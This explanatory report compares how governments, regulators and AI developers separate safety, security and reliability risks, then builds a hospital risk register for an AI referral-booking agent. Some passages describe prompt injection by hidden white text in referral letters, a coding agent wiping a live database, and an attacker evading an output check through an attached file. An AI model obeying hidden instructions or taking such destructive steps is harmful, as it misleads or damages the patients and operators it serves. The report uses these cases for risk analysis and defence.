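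The guidance lists ten risks of AI in such plants, with their effects. Cybersecurity and reliability are each listed as risks, along with problems such as poor data and operators losing the skill to work without the AI. Safety appears only among the effects, for eight of the ten risks. The guidance therefore treats attacks and unreliable models as causes, and danger to people as a possible result of either. Operators don't have to decide whether an event belongs to security or safety, because they record both the cause and the effect.

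The reliability row contains the firmest advice. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. One reason is that these models can invent plausible false information, and CISA also notes that engineers usually build some randomness into the models' answers. Predictive models are more common near the machinery, where they can detect unusual readings from a pump, while language models are typically used in the business offices on exported data.

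In one worked example, a company has an industrial generator that breaks down too often and considers an AI system to predict failures 30 days ahead. If the predictions are wrong, the company could replace good equipment too early. The safety and security requirements include protecting the data, keeping the system to 80% of the network's capacity and making false alarms rare. Making false alarms rare is really a reliability requirement, but it belongs with safety and security because false alarms distract operators and can lead them to make mistakes.

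ADMIN Magazine's *CISA Releases Guidelines for AI Integration in Operational Technology* quotes CISA using the phrase "safety, security, and reliability" for what operators must protect. The phrase describes the plant rather than categories of AI risk.

NIST wants to make the vocabulary more consistent. Its April concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), proposes applying the characteristics of the AI RMF to infrastructure and harmonising key definitions between AI and the sectors that use it. These sectors have strict requirements, including behaviour that is the same every time and equipment that fails safely. Language models currently do badly on the first, as tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed, so operators may have to put ordinary software between the model and the machinery.

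### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the voluntary NIST, DHS and CISA documents, the European Union's AI Act is law. A company that breaks its rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

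Accuracy and robustness cover most of what engineers call reliability. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its interactions with people and other systems. The Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. If a system keeps learning after release, the supplier must address the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.

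The cybersecurity part covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how a system works by exploiting its weaknesses, including poisoned data, inputs that trick the model and attacks on confidentiality. The patient with the white text fits this description. The employee who edits the agent's instructions to favour his relatives fits it badly, because he isn't a third party. The patient who forges a whole letter doesn't fit well either, because he exploits no weakness in the software.

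Safety is missing from Article 15 because it is a purpose of the whole law. Article 9 requires suppliers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Article 9 could cover the blank urgency field if the supplier expected doctors to leave fields empty. It also covers the urgency score that misses patients in the poorest district, because discrimination threatens fundamental rights.

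None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. A hospital in the EU would need legal advice on whether its booking agent is high-risk, which depends on whether the agent counts as a listed use of AI or as a medical device.

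### The developers' own frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models have written frameworks for a narrower problem, preventing their models from causing catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangerous abilities: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. It has separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, and a third set of controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model.

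Anthropic made a similar separation when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its security standard made the model's weights harder to steal, while its deployment standard was aimed specifically at stopping users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In both cases "security" mainly means protecting the model, as it does under the direction rule. But the company does this largely to protect the outside world, because a thief could remove the refusals from a stolen copy and use it to make weapons. A security measure can therefore have a safety purpose.

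Neither framework has a category for ordinary reliability. This is consistent with the frameworks' own terms, because ranking one referral letter in ten wrongly doesn't make a model more likely to help build a weapon. But a hospital can't take a favourable result under such a framework as evidence that the model is good enough to sort its letters.

### The renaming of the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025.

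The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud or child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

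Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change and the new focus would protect citizens from people who want to use AI against them. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias, and warned that many harms to people and society could go unaddressed. Kyle and Birtwistle can both be partly right. The institute's tests for weapons and cyberattacks continued, but it had also promised to study AI's effects on society. That work is harder to defend when money is short after a public statement that the institute won't focus on bias.

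"Security" in the new name means national security, which depends on how serious a threat to the country is and not on where it comes from. Neither the direction rule nor the intent rule fits this meaning. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a weapon harms the outside world, which is a safety matter under the direction rule. The intent rule seems to suit this case better, because he acts on purpose. But the institute also studies how to keep AI systems from escaping human control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme of alignment research. Lin and colleagues would call this work safety.

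The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, the centre became industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and joint research. Its tasks include developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and making voluntary agreements with developers.

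In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Others were already worried about the institute's direction. Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025) reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness. One researcher told the magazine to expect unfair, discriminatory and unsafe AI.

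The critics and MacKenzie were looking at different parts of the mandate. Testing models for dangerous abilities survived the renaming, as it did in Britain. Work on harms such as the missed patients in the poorest district lost official support, and NIST's 2023 framework classes those harms under fairness, not safety. The renaming alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, which follows from the government's decisions about which harms to study.

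In autumn 2026 the American centre, CAISI, changed its name again. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the old term no longer does justice to what the technology can do. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and mentions a poll in which 71% of Americans preferred stricter guardrails. CAISI is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its stated purpose includes "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial systems.

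The order doesn't require agencies to rewrite historical documents, so the 2023 framework can keep its title. NIST was still using both terms on the same web page the day after the order, and anyone searching its site for guidance on a risk may have to try both.

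## Sorting the risks of one deployment, step by step

The hospital's IT staff can write a risk register before they switch the booking agent on, without waiting for governments to agree on a vocabulary. The register is a table that lists each risk with its cause, its owner, a countermeasure and evidence that the countermeasure works. The three categories help the staff choose the owner and the kind of evidence.

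### The boundary and the events

The staff first list what belongs to the system. They keep everything inside the earlier boundary (the model, its instructions, data and connections, and the clerk's daily check) and add the nurse who reads the letters the agent passes on.

This description needs a date because it won't stay true. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* (Menon and Vidalis) points out that common methods of safety analysis assume a fixed system boundary, while security specialists expect it to move when somebody connects new equipment or an attacker brings in malicious code. Staff should review the register again whenever anyone connects the agent to something new, such as the pharmacy.

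Next they list events, giving a cause and a result for each. "Hidden text in a letter makes the agent rank it urgent" is a useful entry, but nobody could act on "security breach."

If only security staff wrote the list, it would probably contain too many attacks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents with AI agents, including researchers' demonstrations and developers' own tests. Somebody suffered real harm in 72 of them, and 62 of those had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that the live website also used. The true share of attacks may be higher, because accidents are usually obvious at once while a security breach can continue unnoticed (Menon and Vidalis).

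Experts' priorities also differ from the incident record. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of the risks of applications built on language models with a ranking based on a large collection of incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the incident data these risks ranked twelfth and second. The incident ranks are very uncertain, most of them by ten places or more, so the hospital shouldn't simply replace the experts' ranking with the incident ranking.

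The causes that Wang and colleagues use to label incidents can help the staff extend their list. An agent may act on the wrong record, ignore an explicit rule, make things worse while recovering from an error, or take a drastic step that needed a person's confirmation. The staff can ask how each of these could happen with their own letters and calendar.

### Category, owner and countermeasure

For each event, the staff decide whether it can harm people outside the system (safety), whether somebody causes it on purpose (security), and whether the agent departs from its written instructions (reliability).

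The main category depends on the cause, because the cause determines what kind of work will help. A risk belongs under security if somebody causes the problem on purpose, under reliability if nobody does and the agent departs from its instructions, and under safety if the agent follows its instructions and people are still harmed by accident. Any other category that applies goes in the same cell. When time is short, the rows where patients could be harmed come first.

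| Event | Harm outside / on purpose / departs from instructions | Category | Owner | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent rank a letter urgent | Yes / yes / yes | Security; also safety and reliability | Head of IT | Hold letters whose file text differs from the visible page | Share of planted letters held, including ones that testers rewrote to get past the check |
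| An employee edits the instructions to favour relatives | Yes / yes / no | Security; also safety | Internal auditor | A second person approves each change | A trial edit without approval fails |
| A former employee copies the instructions | No / yes / no | Security | Head of IT | Cancel passwords on the last day of work | Leavers' passwords fail in a monthly trial |
| The agent treats a blank urgency field as routine | Yes / no / no | Safety | Clinical safety lead, a senior doctor | Send these letters to the nurse | No booking from such a letter without the nurse's name |
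| The agent ranks the same letter differently on two days | Yes / no / yes | Reliability; also safety | Agent manager in IT | Rank each letter twice and send disagreements to the nurse | Repeated runs on old letters after every model update |
| The agent books a patient with the same name as the right one | Yes / no / yes | Reliability; also safety | Agent manager in IT | Ordinary software compares date of birth and record number | Trial letters for near-identical patients cause no wrong bookings |
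| The agent clears a whole clinic while fixing a clash | Yes / no / yes | Reliability; also safety | Agent manager in IT | Let the agent add appointments but not delete them | Every deletion it tries on a copy of the calendar fails |
| The AI company's service stops for a day | Yes / no / yes | Reliability; also safety | Booking manager | Clerks book by hand | Time that clerks need for a day's letters in a practice run |

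A row can have several categories but only one owner, a named person with the power to change the cause. The internal auditor owns the row about edited instructions because the IT staff shouldn't supervise themselves. The head of IT owns the hidden-text row and is responsible for the check, but the clinical safety lead decides how long a letter can safely wait. The row lists her as someone the owner must consult, so that a patient who loses a slot isn't overlooked in a security report.

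A row that seems to need two owners usually contains two risks. Here, one is that patients hide text and the other is that urgent slots run out. Urgent slots can also run out because of a flu epidemic or a doctor's illness, so the second risk needs its own row regardless of hidden text. Its countermeasure is to keep a few slots free. The staff split the entry, give the second row to the clinic manager and write each row's number in the other.

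Safety and security also have different tests for accepting the risk that remains. Safety uses the "reasonably practicable" test, while Menon and Vidalis explain that an organisation's own appetite for risk governs much of its security. The hospital may accept the risk that somebody copies its instructions, since it bears the loss itself. In a row where patients bear the loss, it should apply the safety test even if the main category is security.

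### Evidence that a countermeasure works

Wang and colleagues test what caused an incident by rebuilding it twice, once with the suspected hazard and once without it. In their reconstruction of the accident with Replit's coding agent, one copy of the project ran its tests on the live database and the other on a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the live database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one. The hospital can use the same method by giving the agent a letter with white text and an otherwise identical letter without it. If the agent ranks both letters urgent, the white text isn't the reason.

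A few clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If none of *n* runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), the upper end of a 95% interval. That limit is 20% after 15 clean runs and 11% after 30, and it takes about 380 to get below 1%. The hospital has thousands of old letters, so it can run enough tests for ordinary mistakes. For attacks, the formula applies only to the tricks the testers tried. Wang and colleagues describe a check that searched outgoing messages for account balances, which an attacker got around by asking for the balances in an attached file.

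A countermeasure can also stop useful work. When a simulated user had to confirm risky steps, none of the five models in the study caused harm. But one, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four finished a larger share with confirmation than without. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but they give the hospital a reason to record how many letters the agent still handles after each change.

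Warnings take less work to add. When a message after each tool's output named the hazard and its consequence, all five models did less harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 2% of runs. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%. For example, the hospital's calendar software could return a warning that moving an appointment would delay a patient with suspected cancer. This works only for events already in the register, because someone must know about a hazard to write a warning about it.

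### A filter that holds back letters

The side effects of the filter that checks for hidden text depend on how many letters it holds back. Suppose the hospital shares the filter with 49 others, and together they receive 10,000 letters a day, ten of them malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious letters and wrongly stops 2% of the rest.

| | Held | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
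| Genuine | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All letters | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Only about 4.5% of the held letters are malicious. The filter holds just twenty of every thousand genuine letters, but genuine letters outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so it holds far more genuine letters than malicious ones. Holding every malicious letter would raise the malicious share only to 4.8%. For half of the held letters to be malicious, the filter would have to hold fewer than one genuine letter in a thousand.

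A filter that deleted these letters would deprive about 200 patients a day of their referrals. Holding the letters is better, but if one genuine letter in fifty describes something serious, the filter would still delay four seriously ill patients a day. If a cheat displaces another patient at most 30% of the time, as assumed earlier, stopping 9.5 cheats a day would protect fewer than three patients a day, even if every trick would have worked. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, about 3% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the filter would protect at most about one patient every twelve days.

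The filter is therefore worth having only if somebody reads the held letters the same day. Each hospital would have about four a day, which would take a nurse ten minutes to read. A central office for all fifty hospitals would have almost nine hours of reading a day, and its staff might grow careless because about 95% of the letters would be harmless. The hospital should also measure the 2% separately for each surgery, since letters on old templates may make up most of it.

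This delay gets its own row in the register. Nobody causes it on purpose and the filter follows its rule, so its main category is safety and the clinical safety lead owns it. The head of IT still owns the row for hidden text. The evidence for the new row is the longest time any held letter waited.

The number of malicious letters won't stay at ten either. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequence, which assumes that the two are independent. Menon and Vidalis point out that for attacks they aren't, since a larger prize attracts more attackers. If the wait for a routine appointment grows from one month to six, more patients will try to cheat, and each stolen slot will do more damage.

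### When the filter breaks

A fail-open control lets everything through when it breaks, and a fail-closed control lets nothing through. Whether either behaviour is safe depends on where the control is used. For example, the lock on a fire exit should fail open to let people out, but the lock on a drug cupboard should fail closed.

If the filter crashes for a day and fails open, the agent will probably read no hidden text before the repair, because at the rate above the hospital gets a malicious letter about every five days. If the filter fails closed, two hundred letters wait, about four of them describing serious illness. This comparison favours failing open if the crash happens at random, but a patient who knew how to crash the filter could send one letter to do so and another with the hidden text.

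While the filter is down, the hospital could let the agent keep ranking letters but not book anything. The nurse would read only the letters that doctors marked urgent, because reading all two hundred would take her more than eight hours. The other letters would wait until the filter works again or another nurse can help. The connection to patient records, however, should fail closed for the agent and stay open for the nurse, because the agent can do without the records for a day.

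Security staff who discover a break-in often isolate the affected machine, or switch it off and restore a backup. Menon and Vidalis warn that isolating one part of a larger system isn't necessarily safe, and that a sudden shutdown can prevent the system from losing functions gradually. If the clinics print their daily patient lists through the agent's connection to the calendar, doctors wouldn't know who was coming after staff cut that connection.

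Security specialists may also let an attack continue so they can study it, but safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm go on. Suppose the head of IT wants to leave the hidden-text trick working for a week to find out how many patients know it. The clinical safety lead could agree if the nurse ranked those letters herself in the meantime.

### Urgent patches and slow tests

Suppose the program that reads scanned letters has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the server with a specially made letter. The supplier announces the flaw on a Friday and releases a patch, which attackers can also use to find the flaw. But the patch changes how the program reads letters, so the program might now omit a line that mentions weight loss. The hospital's full test takes two weeks.

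Safety engineers and security specialists have conflicting rules about patching. Menon and Vidalis explain that safety engineers must retest a critical system after any change, including a patch, as thoroughly as its importance to safety requires. Security specialists treat prompt patching as normal maintenance. The faulty CrowdStrike update showed how much damage an update can do when nobody tries it on a small group first, but each day without a patch gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw it would fix.

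Menon and Vidalis propose resolving such conflicts through defence in depth, which means overlapping protections so that one failure doesn't bring down the system. The hospital gives priority to one side's measure and adds a layer of protection on the other side to cover the danger this creates.

For example, the hospital could install the patch on Friday evening after a trial on 100 old letters. If the trial shows no mistakes, the error rate is probably below about 4%, which isn't low enough. While the full test runs, the nurse could compare 20 new letters a day with the original pages, which would take 50 minutes a day. Two weeks without a mistake would bring the total to 380 letters, enough to put the rate below 1%. The staff would also keep the old version ready in case something went wrong.

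The hospital could instead wait for the full test and accept only typed letters for two weeks. This would remove the risk from scanned letters but slow down surgeries that still send paper. The choice depends mostly on whether attackers are already using the flaw. The staff should write down in advance who decides and which short trial to run first, because the person on duty on a Friday evening may never have seen the register.

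### Two teams with agreed points of exchange

Johnson and Kelly propose that safety and security specialists keep their own methods, which requires a way to ensure that they talk to each other in time. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, develops a framework for this based on synchronisation points, agreed moments when each side gives the other the information it needs.

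The technical part of the framework has five steps. First, the specialists agree on their goals, terms and synchronisation points. Second, each discipline describes its own process. Third, each sets out its own argument that the system is acceptable. Fourth, the specialists link the two sets of documents, for example by connecting a security weakness to the hazard it could cause. Fifth, they update the links as the system changes. Another part of the framework covers people and organisations, because Johnson found that unclear responsibilities and poor procedures for accepting risk are also obstacles.

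The hospital could use four synchronisation points.

| When | What the head of IT brings | What the clinical safety lead brings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent goes live | The ways an attacker could change a ranking | The longest safe wait for each kind of letter |
| Before a new countermeasure | What the measure would block | Which patients might wait longer because of it |
| Before an urgent patch | How soon attackers are likely to use the flaw | The trials that must come first |
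| After an incident | Which letters the attacker altered | Which patients lost a slot |

A meeting before the filter went in would have exposed the problem with the held letters. The head of IT might have thought a 2% error rate was good, but the clinical safety lead would have asked which patients the errors affected.

People at the same meeting could spot a conflict over duplication. The clinical safety lead might ask for a second model, from another company, to rank every letter and catch the first one's mistakes. But Menon and Vidalis note that more components and suppliers give attackers more places to attack. A second company would also be reading patients' letters.

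After an incident, the two sides must also agree on whom to tell. Menon and Vidalis describe a safety culture that encourages people to publicise accidents and near misses, while security specialists worry that details of a weakness will help other attackers. The hospital could warn the other 49 at once and tell the public after they have fixed the weakness.

Johnson's partial evaluation, based on case studies, found the framework somewhat useful for linking the two disciplines' work and finding organisational gaps, but did not show that it prevents accidents. Meetings also take time from busy people, but for one booking agent, the two specialists could probably go through the table above in an hour.

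### Would two teams sort the same way?

A register is less useful for comparing hospitals if different teams would sort the same events into different categories. No known study measures how consistently people sort AI risks into security, safety and reliability. The closest evidence comes from people who sorted AI incidents by other schemes.

Most of them report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

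κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases two people agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose two teams sort 50 events and agree on 40, so p_o is 0.80. If each team puts 40% of the events under security, 30% under safety and 30% under reliability, p_e is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, and κ is about 0.70. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

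Engineers agree well when they sort failures of one kind with a shared rulebook. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 breakdowns of AI services into four causes, such as infrastructure failures and wrong model settings. A second round of labelling on 31 of them gave an agreement score (kappa) of 0.89. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its author and an engineer at Meta on 20 incidents. Two of these involved invented legal advice or citations and could have been classified by mechanism or by legal consequences, and both people chose the consequences. With only 20 cases and two people, this result may not hold for other teams.

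Agreement falls when people have to judge intentions or severity. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 150. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, both below the conventional 0.80 for firm conclusions. They disagreed most about categories that are hard to separate, including improper and malicious use. This is a problem for the intent rule, which relies on people telling mistakes from malice.

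MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a trial in which two experts classified ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act and 0.31 for the severity of harm. The project uses language models to label the other incidents, and after the researchers refined the models' instructions, the best model matched or exceeded the human agreement level on all five schemes. With ten incidents, one changed label can move a score by a tenth. Wang and colleagues had two language models label their incidents, and the models agreed with kappas of 0.65 to 0.88 on six questions, including whether there was an adversary. Two models given the same instructions may agree for reasons that don't apply to two hospital teams.

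The largest collections don't settle the question. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports, offers several classification schemes from different contributors. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes MIT's collection of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A single reviewer sorted each risk, discussing it with colleagues where necessary. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks reliably.

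The best evidence on the line between safety and security is indirect. *AgentAuditor* (2025) sorted 4,527 records of AI agents at work into the two groups. Language models sorted them badly in early trials, so human experts did it using written criteria and could put a record in both groups. In the finished test sets, "unauthorized access" is the largest type of risk under safety and the second largest under security. The safety set also includes cases where agents obeyed hidden instructions in a document, a risk listed mainly under security in the hospital's register.

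Risk registers can differ because their templates use different categories, even before anyone has judged a risk. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) combines safety and security into one dimension for rating AI systems and puts reliability under performance and robustness. A hospital that used this model couldn't compare its register row by row with one that used the three categories.

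The hospital can test its consistency in an afternoon by having two groups sort the same 50 events independently, then compare categories and owners. If they disagree on the category but name the same owner and countermeasure, the disagreement matters little. If they name different owners, the rule for choosing the main category needs an extra sentence. Three people who label an event with several categories can instead measure their overlap by dividing the number of shared labels by the number of all labels used. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average overlap of 0.71 for three researchers who tagged five AI security incidents, and about 0.55 when ChatGPT tagged alongside people.

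### Harms without a row

Some harms fit none of the three categories well. The MIT repository has seven domains of risk, including discrimination, misinformation, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. More than three quarters of the 74 documents discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm, but the hospital's staff would seldom identify it by asking their three questions.

One gap in the three categories is rights. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They classify the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms because he had no physical injury. The detector's error was a reliability failure, but a more accurate detector still wouldn't ensure that a person checks the next alarm before the police arrive. Similarly, a hospital patient who can't get anyone to reconsider her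 ranking has a grievance even if the ranking was right.

A privacy risk belongs under security only when somebody gets information without permission. Suppose the contract allows the AI company to keep patients' letters and use them to improve its products. Many patients would object, even though nobody has broken in, the agent follows its instructions, and no patient is ill because of it. The hospital's data protection officer should be responsible for a row on this risk, with a contract that forbids the practice as the countermeasure and an inspection of the company's records as the evidence.

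Effects on workers are also easy to miss. The agent may replace most of the booking clerks, and almost every countermeasure in the register has added to the nurse's work. She now deals with blank fields, held letters, disagreements between rankings and comparisons after a patch. Each takes her a few minutes, but nobody has added up the time. A column for staff time would show the total, though not whether the job is still a good one.

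Harm that builds up slowly is the hardest to record because a register lists events. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot character. They point out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold, so checking messages one at a time can miss it. *AgentAuditor* gives a financial example in which an assistant makes a series of valid transfers that together lock up money the customer needs.

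The booking agent could do something similar. Doctors may learn that alarming words get their patients seen sooner and gradually use more of them. Each letter is honest enough and each ranking follows the instructions. But if the share of urgent rankings rises from 10% to 25% over two years, urgent patients wait longer and the "urgent" label stops being useful. The biased urgency score develops unnoticed in the same way.

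The staff can give each such trend its own row, with a number, a limit and a date instead of an event. For example, on the first Monday of each month, the clinical safety lead could check the share of letters ranked urgent, for the whole town and for each district. If the share has risen by more than two percentage points since the agent started, the lead could have a doctor reread a sample. The limit should apply to the total rise since the start, because a rise of one point a month would never exceed a two-point limit on month-to-month change.
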